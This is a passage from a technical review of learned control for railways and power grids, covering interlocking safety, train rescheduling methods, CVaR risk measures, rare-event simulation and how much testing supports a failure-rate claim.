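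The risk budget on varied tracks was one in ten million per run. SBB runs about 10,000 trains a day. If each had that budget, together they would be allowed one failure every 1,000 days. The true rate could be far lower, but a railway would have to compare the guaranteed figure with its safety integrity level, which sets how rare dangerous failures must be.

### Why the interlocking should stay fixed

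A learned driving policy can save energy or time because many different speeds are safe. A learned interlocking, however, could at best permit the same routes as a correct conventional one, since any difference would mean refusing a safe route or allowing an unsafe one. Extra capacity comes from choosing better among the permitted routes, which a policy can do from outside the interlocking.

The logic is also well suited to proof. Sections are free or occupied, points are locked or not, and the rules for a junction depend mostly on equipment nearby. Engineers can therefore check by computer that no combination of inputs clears two conflicting signals. Testing a neural network gives much weaker evidence of safety. If a learned interlocking made one wrong decision in a million, and 10,000 trains a day each needed 30 routes, it would make a mistake about every three days, though not every mistake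 would cause a collision.

Every learned policy described here is safer because an independent system can stop the train. If the interlocking were trained on the same data as the policy, both could make the same mistake at the same time.

Some conventional rules are more cautious than they need to be. For example, the timer that keeps a cancelled route locked has to allow for the slowest likely stop. If the train reported that it had already stopped, the interlocking could release the route early, which would require better data but no machine learning.

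None of the studies above proposes a learned interlocking. Virtual coupling comes closest to changing the interlocking's role, because it gives on-board controllers part of the job of keeping trains apart. Wu and colleagues describe a proposal to adjust the gap continuously for position errors, communication delays, weather and differences in brakes. Learning could help estimate these, especially the grip on the rails. The safest use would be to lengthen the gap when conditions look poor, while a fixed rule sets the minimum. An error in the estimate could then delay trains but not bring them closer than the rule permits.

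## Rescheduling trains within track capacity

When trains run late, traffic controllers decide the order of trains at each junction, which track each train uses and when it enters the network. The interlocking prevents a poor choice from causing a collision, but such a choice can still bring a whole line to a standstill.

### Choosing the order of trains

Kieu, Nguyen and To (2026), in *An Efficient MaxSAT-DDD Approach for Train Rescheduling*, describe a plan by the time t(i,r) at which each train i enters each track section r. A train may not enter a section before its earliest permitted time e, and it needs a running time R before it can enter the next one:

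t(i,r) ≥ e(i,r)

t(i,next) ≥ t(i,r) + R(i,r)

Two trains i and j that need the same section must also keep a headway h:

t(j,r) ≥ t(i,r) + h(i,j) or t(i,r) ≥ t(j,r) + h(j,i)

The "or" makes the problem difficult because each conflict requires a choice of which train goes first. Suppose two trains approach a junction on separate tracks, one due in three minutes and the other in five, and each needs four minutes to clear the section beyond it. If the earlier train goes first, the later one waits two minutes. If the later train goes first, the earlier one waits six. The first order gives less total delay, but if the later train's delay has four times the weight, the weighted delays are eight and six, so the later train should go first. Twenty such conflicts give about a million combinations of choices, though some contradict each other.

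Kieu and colleagues keep every train on a fixed route. In *DISPLIB*, Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues (2025) allow a choice of tracks. They also keep each section reserved briefly after a train starts to leave it, so that the train's rear can clear the section. They note that even finding a conflict-free plan is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case.

### How two sensible moves cause a deadlock

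Suppose a single-track line runs from A to B with one passing loop halfway. Two block sections lie between the loop and B, with E1 next to the loop and E2 next to B. A train takes four minutes to run through each. An eastbound train from A reaches the loop at minute 8. A westbound train is due to leave B at minute 7.

E2 is free at minute 7, so the westbound train leaves on time. E1 is free at minute 8, so the eastbound train continues without stopping. Both moves avoid a delay, and an interlocking that checks one section at a time would permit both. By minute 12 the trains face each other, and each needs the section the other occupies.

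| Rule | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the next section if it is free | Deadlock | Until someone reverses a train |
| Reserve all the track between the loop and B for one train | Eastbound train waits in the loop until minute 15 | 7 minutes |
| Release the westbound train only when the eastbound train has arrived | Westbound train leaves B at minute 16 | 9 minutes |

At minute 7 the state was still recoverable, because the eastbound train could have waited in the loop, but by minute 8 it no longer was. Many railways prevent this particular deadlock with signalling that locks the direction of the whole single track before a train may enter it.

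Reserving the single track does not help if the loop is full, as in the earlier example with two eastbound trains. Traffic controllers also have to make sure that the next loop has a free track for the train. On a longer line, trains can still block each other. If two eastbound trains fill one loop and two westbound trains fill the next, none of the four can leave, even though all of them may have followed the rule.

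A deadlock check therefore has to look further ahead, but it can ignore speed and braking. *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction* (2021) explains that travel times don't affect whether the trains can avoid deadlock, so the check needs only the routes that the interlocking can lock. A complete plan that brings every train to its destination also proves that the current state is recoverable, and this proof still holds after a delay if the trains keep to the planned order.

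### The Flatland competitions

In Flatland, trains cannot reverse, so two that meet head-on stay stuck for the rest of the episode. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) compares the winning entry, which planned without learning, with three learned policies. The tests grew until a team ran out of time or brought fewer than 25% of its trains to their destinations. The last column below follows from the competition's formula for test sizes.

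| Team | Method | Score | Trains that arrived | Trains in the largest test reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 3,256 |
| JBR_HSE | Reinforcement learning | 214.2 | 78.5% | 1,006 |
| Netcetera | Reinforcement learning | 181.5 | 88.1% | 181 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Reinforcement learning | 127.9 | 66.4% | 181 |

An_Old_Driver's program ranks the trains and plans a path for each in turn, avoiding the paths it has already planned. It then repeatedly replans a small group of trains and keeps the new paths if total travel time falls. When a train breaks down, the others keep to the planned order at every location. In the loop example, if the plan sends the westbound train over E1 first, the eastbound train waits, however late the westbound train is. Laurent and colleagues state that keeping this order guarantees every train can eventually arrive. It can also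 cause unnecessary waiting, so the program replans the affected trains. Even the basic version, without the repeated replanning, scored 282.6, well above the best learned policy.

All three learned entries limited the number of trains on the map. JBR_HSE trained a classifier to predict whether a train would arrive. It at first released only trains with a predicted chance of arrival above 92%, then lowered this threshold during the episode. MARMot-Lab-NUS used hand-written traffic lights that let one train at a time into each cluster of junctions. Netcetera gave priority to the train in conflict with the most others, but found its policy too cautious on large maps.

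The gap was wider in the 2021 competition, where the best learned policy scored 27.9 and the winning planner 141.0. *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned policy that later scored 125.3, between the second- and third-placed planners. Its neural network processes each train's possible paths as a branching tree and combines information from all the trains. The share of trains that arrived fell from 94.3% with seven trains to 39.3% with 425, when an average run took 39 minutes.

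Their reward shows why train release may need its own rule. An arrival had a weight of 5 and a deadlock −2.5. If each stuck train counts as one deadlock and the other terms are ignored, releasing a train raises the expected reward whenever its chance of arriving is above one third. The threshold for JBR_HSE's classifier was initially 92%.

Too much caution also reduces arrivals. After the first phase of training, Jiang and colleagues' policy released only 79.0% of trains, and 70.0% arrived. They replaced the simulator's reward with a bonus for departures, which raised these figures to 99.2% and 86.2%.

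### Separate policies for release and routing

In May 2026, Castagna and colleagues from enliteAI, SBB and the Flatland Association published a test of separate policies for releasing and routing trains. Both policies learned by imitating tree-search runs from which the researchers had removed the trains that failed to arrive. The researchers trained the routing policy first and stopped once more than half of 15 trains arrived on a small map. The release policy began by imitating a simple rule that holds back any train with an immediate conflict on its likely paths. It then learned from further searches with 10, 20 and 50 trains.

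The tests had five levels, with 50 random seeds at each.

| Level | Trains | Map size in cells | Cities | Chance that a train breaks down at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 30 × 30 | 2 | 1 in 540 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 × 30 | 2 | 1 in 900 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 × 30 | 3 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 × 35 | 3 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 4 | 80 | 35 × 30 | 5 | 1 in 7,200 |

The levels differ mainly in how crowded the track is. Each train breaks down less often at higher levels, so the whole fleet has about one breakdown every 80 to 90 steps at every level.

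Castagna and colleagues compared their policies with four others: a greedy rule that always moves a train closer to its target, a planner based on An_Old_Driver's method, a rule-based method for avoiding deadlocks, and Jiang and colleagues' policy. With seven or ten trains, all except the greedy rule performed about equally well, and the planner brought the most trains to their destinations. The new policies did best in heavier traffic. With 80 trains, about half arrived and on average no more than four were stuck in a deadlock, hence the reported deadlock rate below 5%. Castagna and colleagues claim nearly twice as many arrivals as rule-based methods and single learned policies, but they give their results as charts, without exact figures for each method.

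If 40 trains arrive and four are stuck, about 36 others never left or were still travelling when time ran out. The low deadlock rate therefore comes partly from keeping trains out of the network. Cancellations rose under the heaviest load, and delays grew with traffic. When the researchers replaced the release policy with a greedy one, results stayed the same with up to ten trains, but deadlocks in dense traffic became about as common as under the fully greedy rule.

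All trains ran at the same constant speed, which made the test harder. With mixed speeds, episodes last longer and at most about 46 of the 80 trains are active at once, compared with about 64 at constant speed. Perfect communication made the test easier, because the release policy needs to know the likely paths of the trains already running. The study also assumed that there were always enough staff and trains.

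The comparison with the planner is doubtful. Castagna and colleagues attribute the planner's weak results to its being designed for trains with mixed speeds. However, Laurent and colleagues report that all trains also had the same speed in the 2020 competition, where the planner brought 98.6% of them to their destinations. Crowding is a more likely reason. A 2020 test with 82 trains used a map of 46 × 46 cells with ten cities, about twice the area that 80 trains had in the new study. Castagna and colleagues also associate the planner with deadlocks, which the winning program's fixed order should have prevented. Their version may have lacked that ordering, so the result does not show that the new policies would beat the complete program.

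### Why arrivals, delay and deadlocks give different rankings

Suppose ten trains have 100 minutes to reach their destinations, and the total delay includes 100 minutes for each train that doesn't arrive.

| Policy | Arrivals | Trains in deadlock | Average delay of arriving trains | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases only six trains | 6 | 0 | 0 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Releases all ten quickly | 8 | 2 | 20 minutes | 360 minutes |
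| Releases all ten slowly | 10 | 0 | 45 minutes | 450 minutes |

Slow release is best for arrivals, and quick release has the lowest total delay even though it deadlocks. Releasing only six trains gives perfect punctuality because the average excludes the four that never left. If each missing train counted as 200 minutes of delay, slow release would have the lowest total delay.

Competition scores also depend on how many tests a team reaches, so a team can score higher even if a smaller share of its trains arrive. In 2020, Netcetera brought a larger share of trains to their destinations than JBR_HSE but scored less, partly because Netcetera stopped at much smaller tests. In 2021, 44.2% of the fourth-placed team's trains arrived, compared with 55.6% of the fifth-placed team's. The scores also reward partial progress. In one of the tests with 400 trains, Jiang and colleagues' policy brought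 34.9% of trains to their destinations but earned 70% of the possible score.

The Flatland Association's *ECML 2026* describes a competition held from May to June 2026 on one map with 28 stations, where trains also had to make intermediate stops. According to the Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics*, a missed stop carried a penalty of 50 and each step of delay at the destination a penalty of 1. A policy would therefore score better by skipping a stop if serving it would add more than 50 steps of delay. The heaviest penalty, 250, was for a collision. Laurent and colleagues use this word for two trains that meet head-on and become deadlocked, and the 2026 rules may use it in the same way. Each train's total penalty was capped at the length of the episode, so further delays or missed stops did not affect the score once a train reached the cap.

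### Comparing learning with optimisation

Unlike the learned policies, optimisation can prove that no better plan exists. Kieu and colleagues use MaxSAT, a method that works with true-or-false statements such as "this train enters this section at 10:04 or later". Some statements, such as the headway rules, must be true, and others add a penalty for delay if they are false.

Listing every possible time would make the problem enormous, so the solver starts with only a few times and adds more wherever the resulting plan breaks a rule. The early versions leave out some rules, so their lowest penalty can't exceed the true minimum. A plan that follows every rule and has a penalty equal to this lower bound is therefore optimal.

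The researchers tested the method on a model of the Bergen Line in Norway, a busy single-track corridor with sidings. They used 24 traffic situations, each modelled at three levels of track detail, and the larger cases had 25 to 30 trains. They compared the method with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, under a time limit of 120 seconds. The average times include only cases with a proven optimum.

| Penalty for delay | MaxSAT: proven optimal | MaxSAT: average time | Gurobi: proven optimal | Gurobi: average time |
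|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises at set thresholds | 72 of 72 | 0.02 s | 72 of 72 | 0.37 s |
| Rounded up to fixed units | 68 of 72 | 0.48 s | 67 of 72 | 1.75 s |
| Rises continuously | 60 of 72 | 4.88 s | 67 of 72 | 0.76 s |

The type of penalty affects the choice of plan as well as the choice of solver. Suppose the penalty rises by one as soon as a train is late, and again after three and six minutes. A plan that makes one train seven minutes late then has a penalty of 3, while a plan that makes four trains one minute late each has a penalty of 4. The first plan has the lower penalty, although its total delay is seven minutes and the second plan's is four.

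CPLEX, another commercial optimiser, proved the optimum in all 72 cases for every type of penalty, but the paper doesn't give its average times. A plan can still be good without a proof that it is optimal. On some of the hardest cases, MaxSAT could not rule out a penalty more than 90% lower, but its plans' penalties were within 5% of the optimum where Gurobi had found it.

| Method | Size of test | Solution quality | Computing time | Guarantee |
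|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castagna and colleagues' policies | 80 trains | About half arrive | Not reported | None |
| Jiang and colleagues' policy | 425 trains | 39.3% arrive | 39 minutes per run | None |
| An_Old_Driver's planner | Up to 3,256 trains | 98.6% arrive across all tests | 8 hours for 362 runs | Every train can eventually arrive |
| MaxSAT | Up to 30 trains | Optimum proven in 60 to 72 of 72 cases | 0.02 to 4.9 seconds on average, when proven | No better plan for the known delays |

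These figures come from different tasks, so they do not show which method would do best on one railway. The MaxSAT method keeps trains on fixed routes, and Kieu and colleagues consider it suitable only for minor delays. Its proof also applies only until the next unexpected breakdown, when the solver has to run again. Kieu and colleagues say controllers typically need an answer within 30 to 60 seconds, so rerunning the solver would usually be fast enough for the problems it solves within a few seconds.

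Larger and more varied problems remain difficult for optimisation too. Kloster and colleagues collected cases from railways in several countries for a competition that ended in 2025, and only a few teams found workable plans for all of them. According to DISPLIB, the first three places went to a tree search, a combination of two methods, and mixed-integer programming, which optimises whole-number and continuous quantities together. The third-placed team had the highest score on one group of cases but scored zero on a larger version of that group. ECML-PKDD's *Discovery Challenges* lists separate tracks for optimisation and reinforcement learning in the 2026 Flatland competition.

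Some researchers combine learning with optimisation. In *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026) train policies to imitate solvers that plan for the whole network. In Flatland, this performed up to 23% better on difficult cases than the learning method they started from. TU Dresden's *Sebastian Sehmisch wins TRA Young Researchers Award 2026* (2026) describes a system in which machine learning shrinks the problem and an optimiser then produces the final plan.

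There is much less evidence from real timetables. *Railway Operation Rescheduling System via Dynamic Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a simulator of trains and passengers to reschedule a whole line when part of it was impassable. The system produced a plan in less than three minutes for one line, and in less than ten for a complex line with four tracks. It did not yet handle the return to the normal timetable after the line reopens. Castagna and colleagues also list a 2024 study by Schneider and colleagues, who trained policies in a detailed private simulator. They tested the policies on different sections of the same network, so it is unclear whether the policies would work on another network.

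## Preparing for rare, high-impact events

Delays and overloads are common, so training includes many examples of late trains to reschedule and overloaded lines to relieve, but it includes few disasters. If one kind of blackout happens once in 10,000 days, a grid policy trained on 1,000 episodes of 28 days will encounter about three such blackouts among some eight million decisions, with a 6% chance of encountering none. These few may also come early in training, when the policy is still failing for many other reasons.

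The usual training objective, expected return, makes this worse because, like an average cost budget, it can hide rare, severe losses. *Adaptive Insurance Reserving with CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes* (2025) points out the same danger for insurers.

### The average over the worst days

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst stated share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. It can be written as

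CVaR = z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / s

where X is the loss, s is the share, and E means the average over all outcomes. The value at risk, z, marks where the worst share begins. For s = 1%, it is the level that losses stay at or below on 99% of days.

Suppose two policies each run a grid for 1,000 days. Policy A avoids redispatch and loses nothing on 990 days, €100,000 on each of nine days and €10 million on one. Policy B pays for a little redispatch and loses €12,000 every day. Policy A's losses total €10.9 million, all on its ten worst days.

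| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 10.9 | 12 | A |
| Value at risk (99%) | 0 | 12 | A |
| CVaR (worst 1%) | 1,090 | 12 | B |
| Worst day | 10,000 | 12 | B |

Minimising the mean or value at risk selects policy A, while minimising CVaR selects policy B. Value at risk favours A because it ignores how bad the losses are beyond the 99% mark. The exact share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages hardly matters in this example. For any share of 1% or more, policy A's CVaR is 10.9 divided by the share, so B is better unless the share is above about 91%.

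CVaR can help even when the disaster is missing from the data. About 37% of 1,000-day samples would not include a day with a loss of 10,000. In those samples, Policy A's mean loss would appear to be 0.9, but the loss on its worst 1% of days would still average about 90. These moderately bad days are a warning sign, though some disasters are not preceded by such days.

The CVaR formula can give wrong results when many days have exactly the same loss, which is normal on a grid that rarely sheds load. *Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (2024), which uses CVaR with deep reinforcement learning on local networks, defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. For policy A that threshold is zero, so the average covers every day and gives 10.9. The paper's second formula multiplies the same losses by their probabilities, adds them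 up and divides by the share. It gives the correct 1,090 for policy A but an incorrect 1,200 for policy B. Both formulas would select A, and both work when losses vary continuously.

The length of the period matters too. Nearly 3% of 30-day months under policy A contain a 10,000 day, so the worst 1% of months total an average of more than 10,000, compared with 360 for policy B. A grid company therefore has to decide whether it cares about bad days or bad months before it chooses the share.

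### Training for the worst outcomes

A risk-sensitive training method puts CVaR in the objective. It estimates the loss threshold z from recent episodes, then adjusts the policy to reduce losses above z. This wastes most of the data. If CVaR covers the worst 1% of episodes, for example, only ten in every thousand affect the update.

*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises the CVaR of the loss in each period, as in the daily example, for problems with a finite number of states and actions. It also combines CVaR with the mean loss, which stops a policy from accepting much higher losses on ordinary days for a small improvement on the worst ones.

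CVaR does not fit easily into a CMDP. The expected cost of a month is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, but the average cost of the worst 1% of months is not the sum of the worst 1% averages for each step, because the worst outcomes for different steps may fall in different months. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that CVaR constraints therefore break the linear structure that standard CMDP methods rely on, and require special training methods.

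For grids, *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to several microgrids, small local networks that can supply themselves. The loss is the total load shedding multiplied by a price. During training, a shared neural network, the critic, uses CVaR to evaluate the microgrids' joint behaviour, and each microgrid's policy learns from that evaluation. CVaR is calculated from a list of solar and demand scenarios and their probabilities, using the formula above, which handles repeated losses correctly. Ten solar and ten demand scenarios would give 100 combinations, but none would include a broken line, so the method would not account for one however much weight it gave to the worst combinations.

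*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) also uses CVaR for grid planning and operation, but solves the problem exactly instead of learning a policy. On problems small enough for both approaches, an exact solution could show how far a learned policy is from optimal.

A method that minimises CVaR still has to estimate it from few disasters. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations. It builds on a method by Davar and colleagues that fits a curve to losses above a high threshold and uses that curve to estimate the far tail. If blackouts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, every tenfold range of sizes contributes equally to the average size. The estimated CVaR then depends heavily on the largest blackout the grid could have, and a curve fitted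 to smaller blackouts cannot determine how large that is.

### Oversampling dangerous cases

Another approach is to simulate dangerous days more often and give each one less weight. If p(x) is the real probability of a case and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, the average loss is

estimated loss = (1/N) × Σ L(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where N is the number of simulated cases and L is the loss in each. The ratio p/q is the importance weight. Policy A's disaster has a probability of 0.001 a day. If the simulator raises this to 0.1, each disaster gets a weight of 0.01 and its loss of 10,000 counts as 100. Other days get a weight of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. A run of 1,000 days now contains about 100 disasters, and the expected result is still 10.9.

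A good choice of q can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. With ordinary sampling, estimating a probability of one in a million to within 1% takes ten billion simulations, according to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), which studies perception errors in vehicles. In theory, a perfect q would need only one simulation, as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) explains. But finding that q requires already knowing the probability being estimated, and good approximations are hard to construct when there are many uncertain quantities.

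A bad choice of q can give worse estimates than ordinary sampling. Suppose the simulator concentrates on storms and reduces the probability of a transformer fire from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Most runs contain no fire, so the estimated loss is too low. When a fire appears, it has a weight of 1,000 and the estimate jumps. The variance depends on the average of L²p²/q², which grows without limit as q approaches zero for a case that contributes to the expected loss.

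Long episodes have the same problem even when q seems harmless, because the weights of all the steps multiply. Suppose a line has a one in 10,000 chance of failing at each five-minute step, or a little under one failure a month, and the simulator makes failures ten times as common. The average squared weight is 1.26 over one day, which is small enough not to matter. Over 30 days it is about 1,100, so as a rough guide 1,100 weighted months give as much information as one ordinary month. If failures are 20 times as common, the 30-day average is six million. The vehicle study smooths its weights for this reason, since limiting the weight of each state does not limit the product. Smoothing reduces the variance but biases the estimate.

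Grid researchers can avoid long products of weights by changing the sampling probabilities of only the first fault. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) randomly draws a line and a fault time, then simulates the grid's response. It keeps the cases in which the stress on a given line exceeds a threshold, and changes the sampling probabilities so that similar faults come up more often. After several rounds, most samples are dangerous, and the weights correct for this oversampling. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) relates the method to the search for the most probable path to a rare failure. According to this paper, the method should greatly reduce variance, but only if the chosen family of distributions suits the problem. Both papers use the method to assess a grid's risk.

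Cascades need a separate weight for each stage, because each stage has its own random outages. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) changes the outage probabilities at every stage and corrects for each change.

Zhou and colleagues oversample dangerous cases when they train their policy for stopping cascades, starting every training run with an outage. On the larger grid, many of these outages affect groups of lines that meet at one point, because outage records show that such groups fail together unusually often. They report no importance weights, and the policy maximises its average return over this list of emergencies. Their test cascades therefore measure how the policy responds to a multiple outage, but do not measure how often one leads to a blackout.

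Leaving out the weights does less harm when responding to outages than when preventing them. The best response to an outage that has already happened does not depend on how often it happens, although a neural network of limited size may fit the common cases at the expense of others. But a policy trained with storms 100 times too frequent will take preventive action too often, paying for redispatch on many days when it isn't worth it. Marzari and colleagues avoided a similar distortion by returning to ordinary starting states before the end of training.

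### Opponents that choose the outages

In adversarial training, the policy tries to maximise its return while an opponent picks disturbances to minimise it, instead of drawing them at random. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Pinto and colleagues with this formulation and describes a version for voltage control by Veith and colleagues, in which a grid operator and an attacker have opposite rewards.

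The opponent needs limits, because no policy can save a grid that has lost all its lines. *Quantum-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment* (2025) limits how many lines the opponent may attack in total and in each attack, and sets a minimum interval between attacks. Its opponent attacks the most heavily loaded lines, which is reasonable, but losing a lightly loaded line may do more harm if it is a town's only backup. In many grid simulators, "opponent" has a looser meaning. In RL2Grid, for example, it disconnects lines at random.

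Within its limits, an opponent also gives equal weight to a failure that happens every year and one that happens every million years, so training may prepare the policy for the wrong one.

In an early RTE study, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) gave the opponent a fixed attack policy on about a third of the 118-busbar grid and used it to test controllers from an L2RPN competition. Some of those trained against attacks had learned to act before a line was lost. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trained the attacker too. In one example, a controller without adversarial training let a line overload at the first step and soon caused a blackout, while the version with adversarial training spread the load better and kept operating.

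Later results are less encouraging. In the comparison by van der Sar and colleagues, training with attacks barely improved PPO's survival under attack and greatly reduced its survival without attacks. Training for five times as long did not help. The two policies also had different training settings, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference. The choice of reward function mattered much more than it had in training without attacks. Depending on the reward, policies trained against the opponent survived between 45% and 74% of the time when there were no attacks. Limiting the policy to nine actions chosen for robust layouts raised survival under attack from 5.7% to 6.9%, a slightly larger gain than from adversarial training.

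Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, report the opposite effect on quiet days. They trained PPO policies on a grid with only five substations, using 18 one-week scenarios and holding back two for testing. They measured how many training steps a policy needed before it could complete an attack-free scenario and never fail it again. The table shows the averages, in millions of steps, over five training runs for one test scenario.

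| What the policy observes | Trained without opponent | Trained with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of individual components | 1.60 | 0.12 |
| Graph of substations | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Plain list of measurements | 1.34 | 0.66 |

The opponent appears to speed up learning by a factor of two to 13, but a run that never became stable was counted as six million steps. The spread of the results suggests that this happened in one of the five runs behind the 1.60 million figure, and that the others probably took about half a million steps each. Adversarial training may therefore have helped mainly by preventing a few failed runs. The policies trained with an opponent also earned lower rewards during training, as expected in a harder environment. Their rewards varied less between runs, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness, but consistent training results do not prove that a policy can survive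 an attack.

A policy can also adapt too closely to one attacker. If the attacker always attacks the most heavily loaded line, the policy may protect that line and leave the others exposed. The 2025 survey describes research on groups of robots in which varying the attacks reduced this problem.

Railways have almost no comparable evidence. No one appears to have published a test of a rescheduling policy trained to minimise CVaR, or trained against an opponent that chooses which trains break down. Flatland's breakdowns are random. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Train Timetable Rescheduling with Graph Representation* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy on increasing levels of delay, which prepares it for bad days but not for an event like the loss of traction power across Switzerland.

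### Reaching rare events in stages

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a disaster F lies beyond a series of warning levels, its probability is

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × … × P(F | last level)

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the chance of reaching the second level from the first. Four stages with a chance of one in ten each give one in 10,000, and each stage is easy to simulate. The simulator saves the runs that reach a level and starts new ones from there. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) points out that this leaves the real probabilities unchanged, so nobody has to find a good q.

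Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, tested a form of splitting on a nine-busbar grid with two wind farms. In each run, they applied a short circuit for a tenth of a second and checked whether the generators stayed synchronised afterwards. Demand at three places and wind speed at two varied at random. The safety margin was how much longer the short circuit could have lasted before the generators lost synchronism.

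The method starts with 1,000 random cases and keeps the 100 closest to instability. From these it generates 900 more cases that are at least as close, then keeps the worst 100 again. After three such rounds, 489 of the 1,000 cases were unstable on average, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.489, or about one in 2,000. The study repeated this procedure 100 times and did the same with ordinary sampling.

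| Method | Simulations | Estimated probability | Standard deviation, relative to the estimate | Unstable cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 3,700 | 0.000489 | 33% | 489 |
| Ordinary sampling | 3,700 | 0.000443 | 69% | 1.6 |
| Ordinary sampling, one large sample | 100,000 | 0.000480 | 14% | 48 |

In 22 of the 100 repetitions, ordinary sampling found no unstable cases and so estimated the risk as zero, whereas splitting found some in every repetition. Splitting found about 300 times as many unstable cases, but they resemble one another because each is generated from an earlier one. Ordinary sampling would therefore need only about five times as many simulations as splitting, or about 19,000, to reach the same accuracy. At 1.5 seconds per simulation, splitting takes an hour and a half instead of eight hours.

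Most of the unstable cases had unusually low demand at one busbar, and Liu and colleagues found that raising that demand, for example by charging storage, made the grid much more robust. Oversampling days with high demand, which many engineers would try first, would not have revealed this. The experiment did not include a learned policy, but engineers could use the same procedure to look for situations in which one fails.

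Splitting would need a good measure of how close the system is to disaster. Levels based on line loading would lead the search away from an overvoltage collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal. According to the 2016 study of cascading outages, splitting also needs careful tuning and can still take a huge number of simulations on a large grid.

The best railway example tests an interlocking rather than a policy. In *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (2016), Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues simulated the station at Braine-l'Alleud in Belgium, which has 32 routes and 12 sets of points. They put errors into the interlocking's data and ran 100 simulated days for each kind of error. Every kind showed up as a safety problem or as a blocked route or component.

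Cappart and colleagues estimated the chance of a collision using splitting with three levels: the interlocking sets two conflicting routes, the trains come within one track section of each other, and they collide. With the error in place, both splitting and ordinary sampling put this chance at about 94% per simulated day, so collisions were too common for the test to show much about rare events. They report that splitting was much faster, averaging 257 seconds against 1,320 for ordinary sampling. However, they ran ordinary sampling as one experiment of 1,000 simulations and splitting as ten experiments of 100. If 257 seconds is the average for one of the ten, splitting took about twice as long in total.

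### How many days without a failure are enough

Suppose a policy has a probability p of causing a disaster on any day, and the days are independent. The chance of n days without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a policy has probability p of failing on any given day, its chance of running n days without a failure falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n days without a failure, p is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence. To support a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000 days, the policy needs about 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years of simulated operation. If it fails once, it needs about 47,000 days, or 130 years.

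A good policy could easily fail this test. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 would pass only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 285,000.

In Grid2Op, simulating 82 years takes 8.6 million steps, or about a day of computing at ten milliseconds per step. Most published tests are much smaller. Malik's shielded policy, for example, survived all 20 episodes with forced outages, but the failure rate could still be as high as 14% per episode at 95% confidence.

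The bound also assumes that the days differ. Zhou and colleagues took demand and generation from a single week, and Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues had 20 weeks. Replaying such data with different random faults adds some variety, but can't produce a cold winter if the data doesn't contain one. If the 30,000 days came in groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, they would count as only 3,000, and the bound would be one in 1,000.

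Other statistical bounds are stricter than this purpose requires. Cappart and colleagues calculate that measuring any probability to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, takes 26,492 simulated days, or about five days of computing. If none of those days had a failure, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about one in 8,800.

### Missing failures and common causes

Importance weights, opponents and splitting can find only events that the simulator can already produce. If the simulator doesn't model generators disconnecting at high voltage, the probability of that failure is zero and no weight can change it. Cappart and colleagues acknowledge that their railway simulator leaves out broken trains and faulty sensors. A simulator of British rail traffic built before August 2019 would probably not have included trains that shut down at 49 Hz and then waited for a technician.

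Common causes of failure are harder to notice, because the simulator may contain each failure but not the link between them. If two power lines each fail on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. But if the lines share a row of towers that a storm brings down once in 10,000 days, a double failure is about 100 times more likely. An importance-sampling study that took its failure probabilities from the independent model would give a very precise estimate that was about 100 times too low.

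Zhou and colleagues use groups of neighbouring lines, which are one way to represent such links. These groups would not have covered the British outage of 2019, when generators far from each other dropped out after one lightning strike.

A shared policy can itself be a common cause of failure. If three regions have independent controllers, each with a 1% chance of mishandling a certain storm, the chance that all three mishandle it is one in a million. If the controllers run copies of the same policy and see similar data, that chance could be close to 1%.

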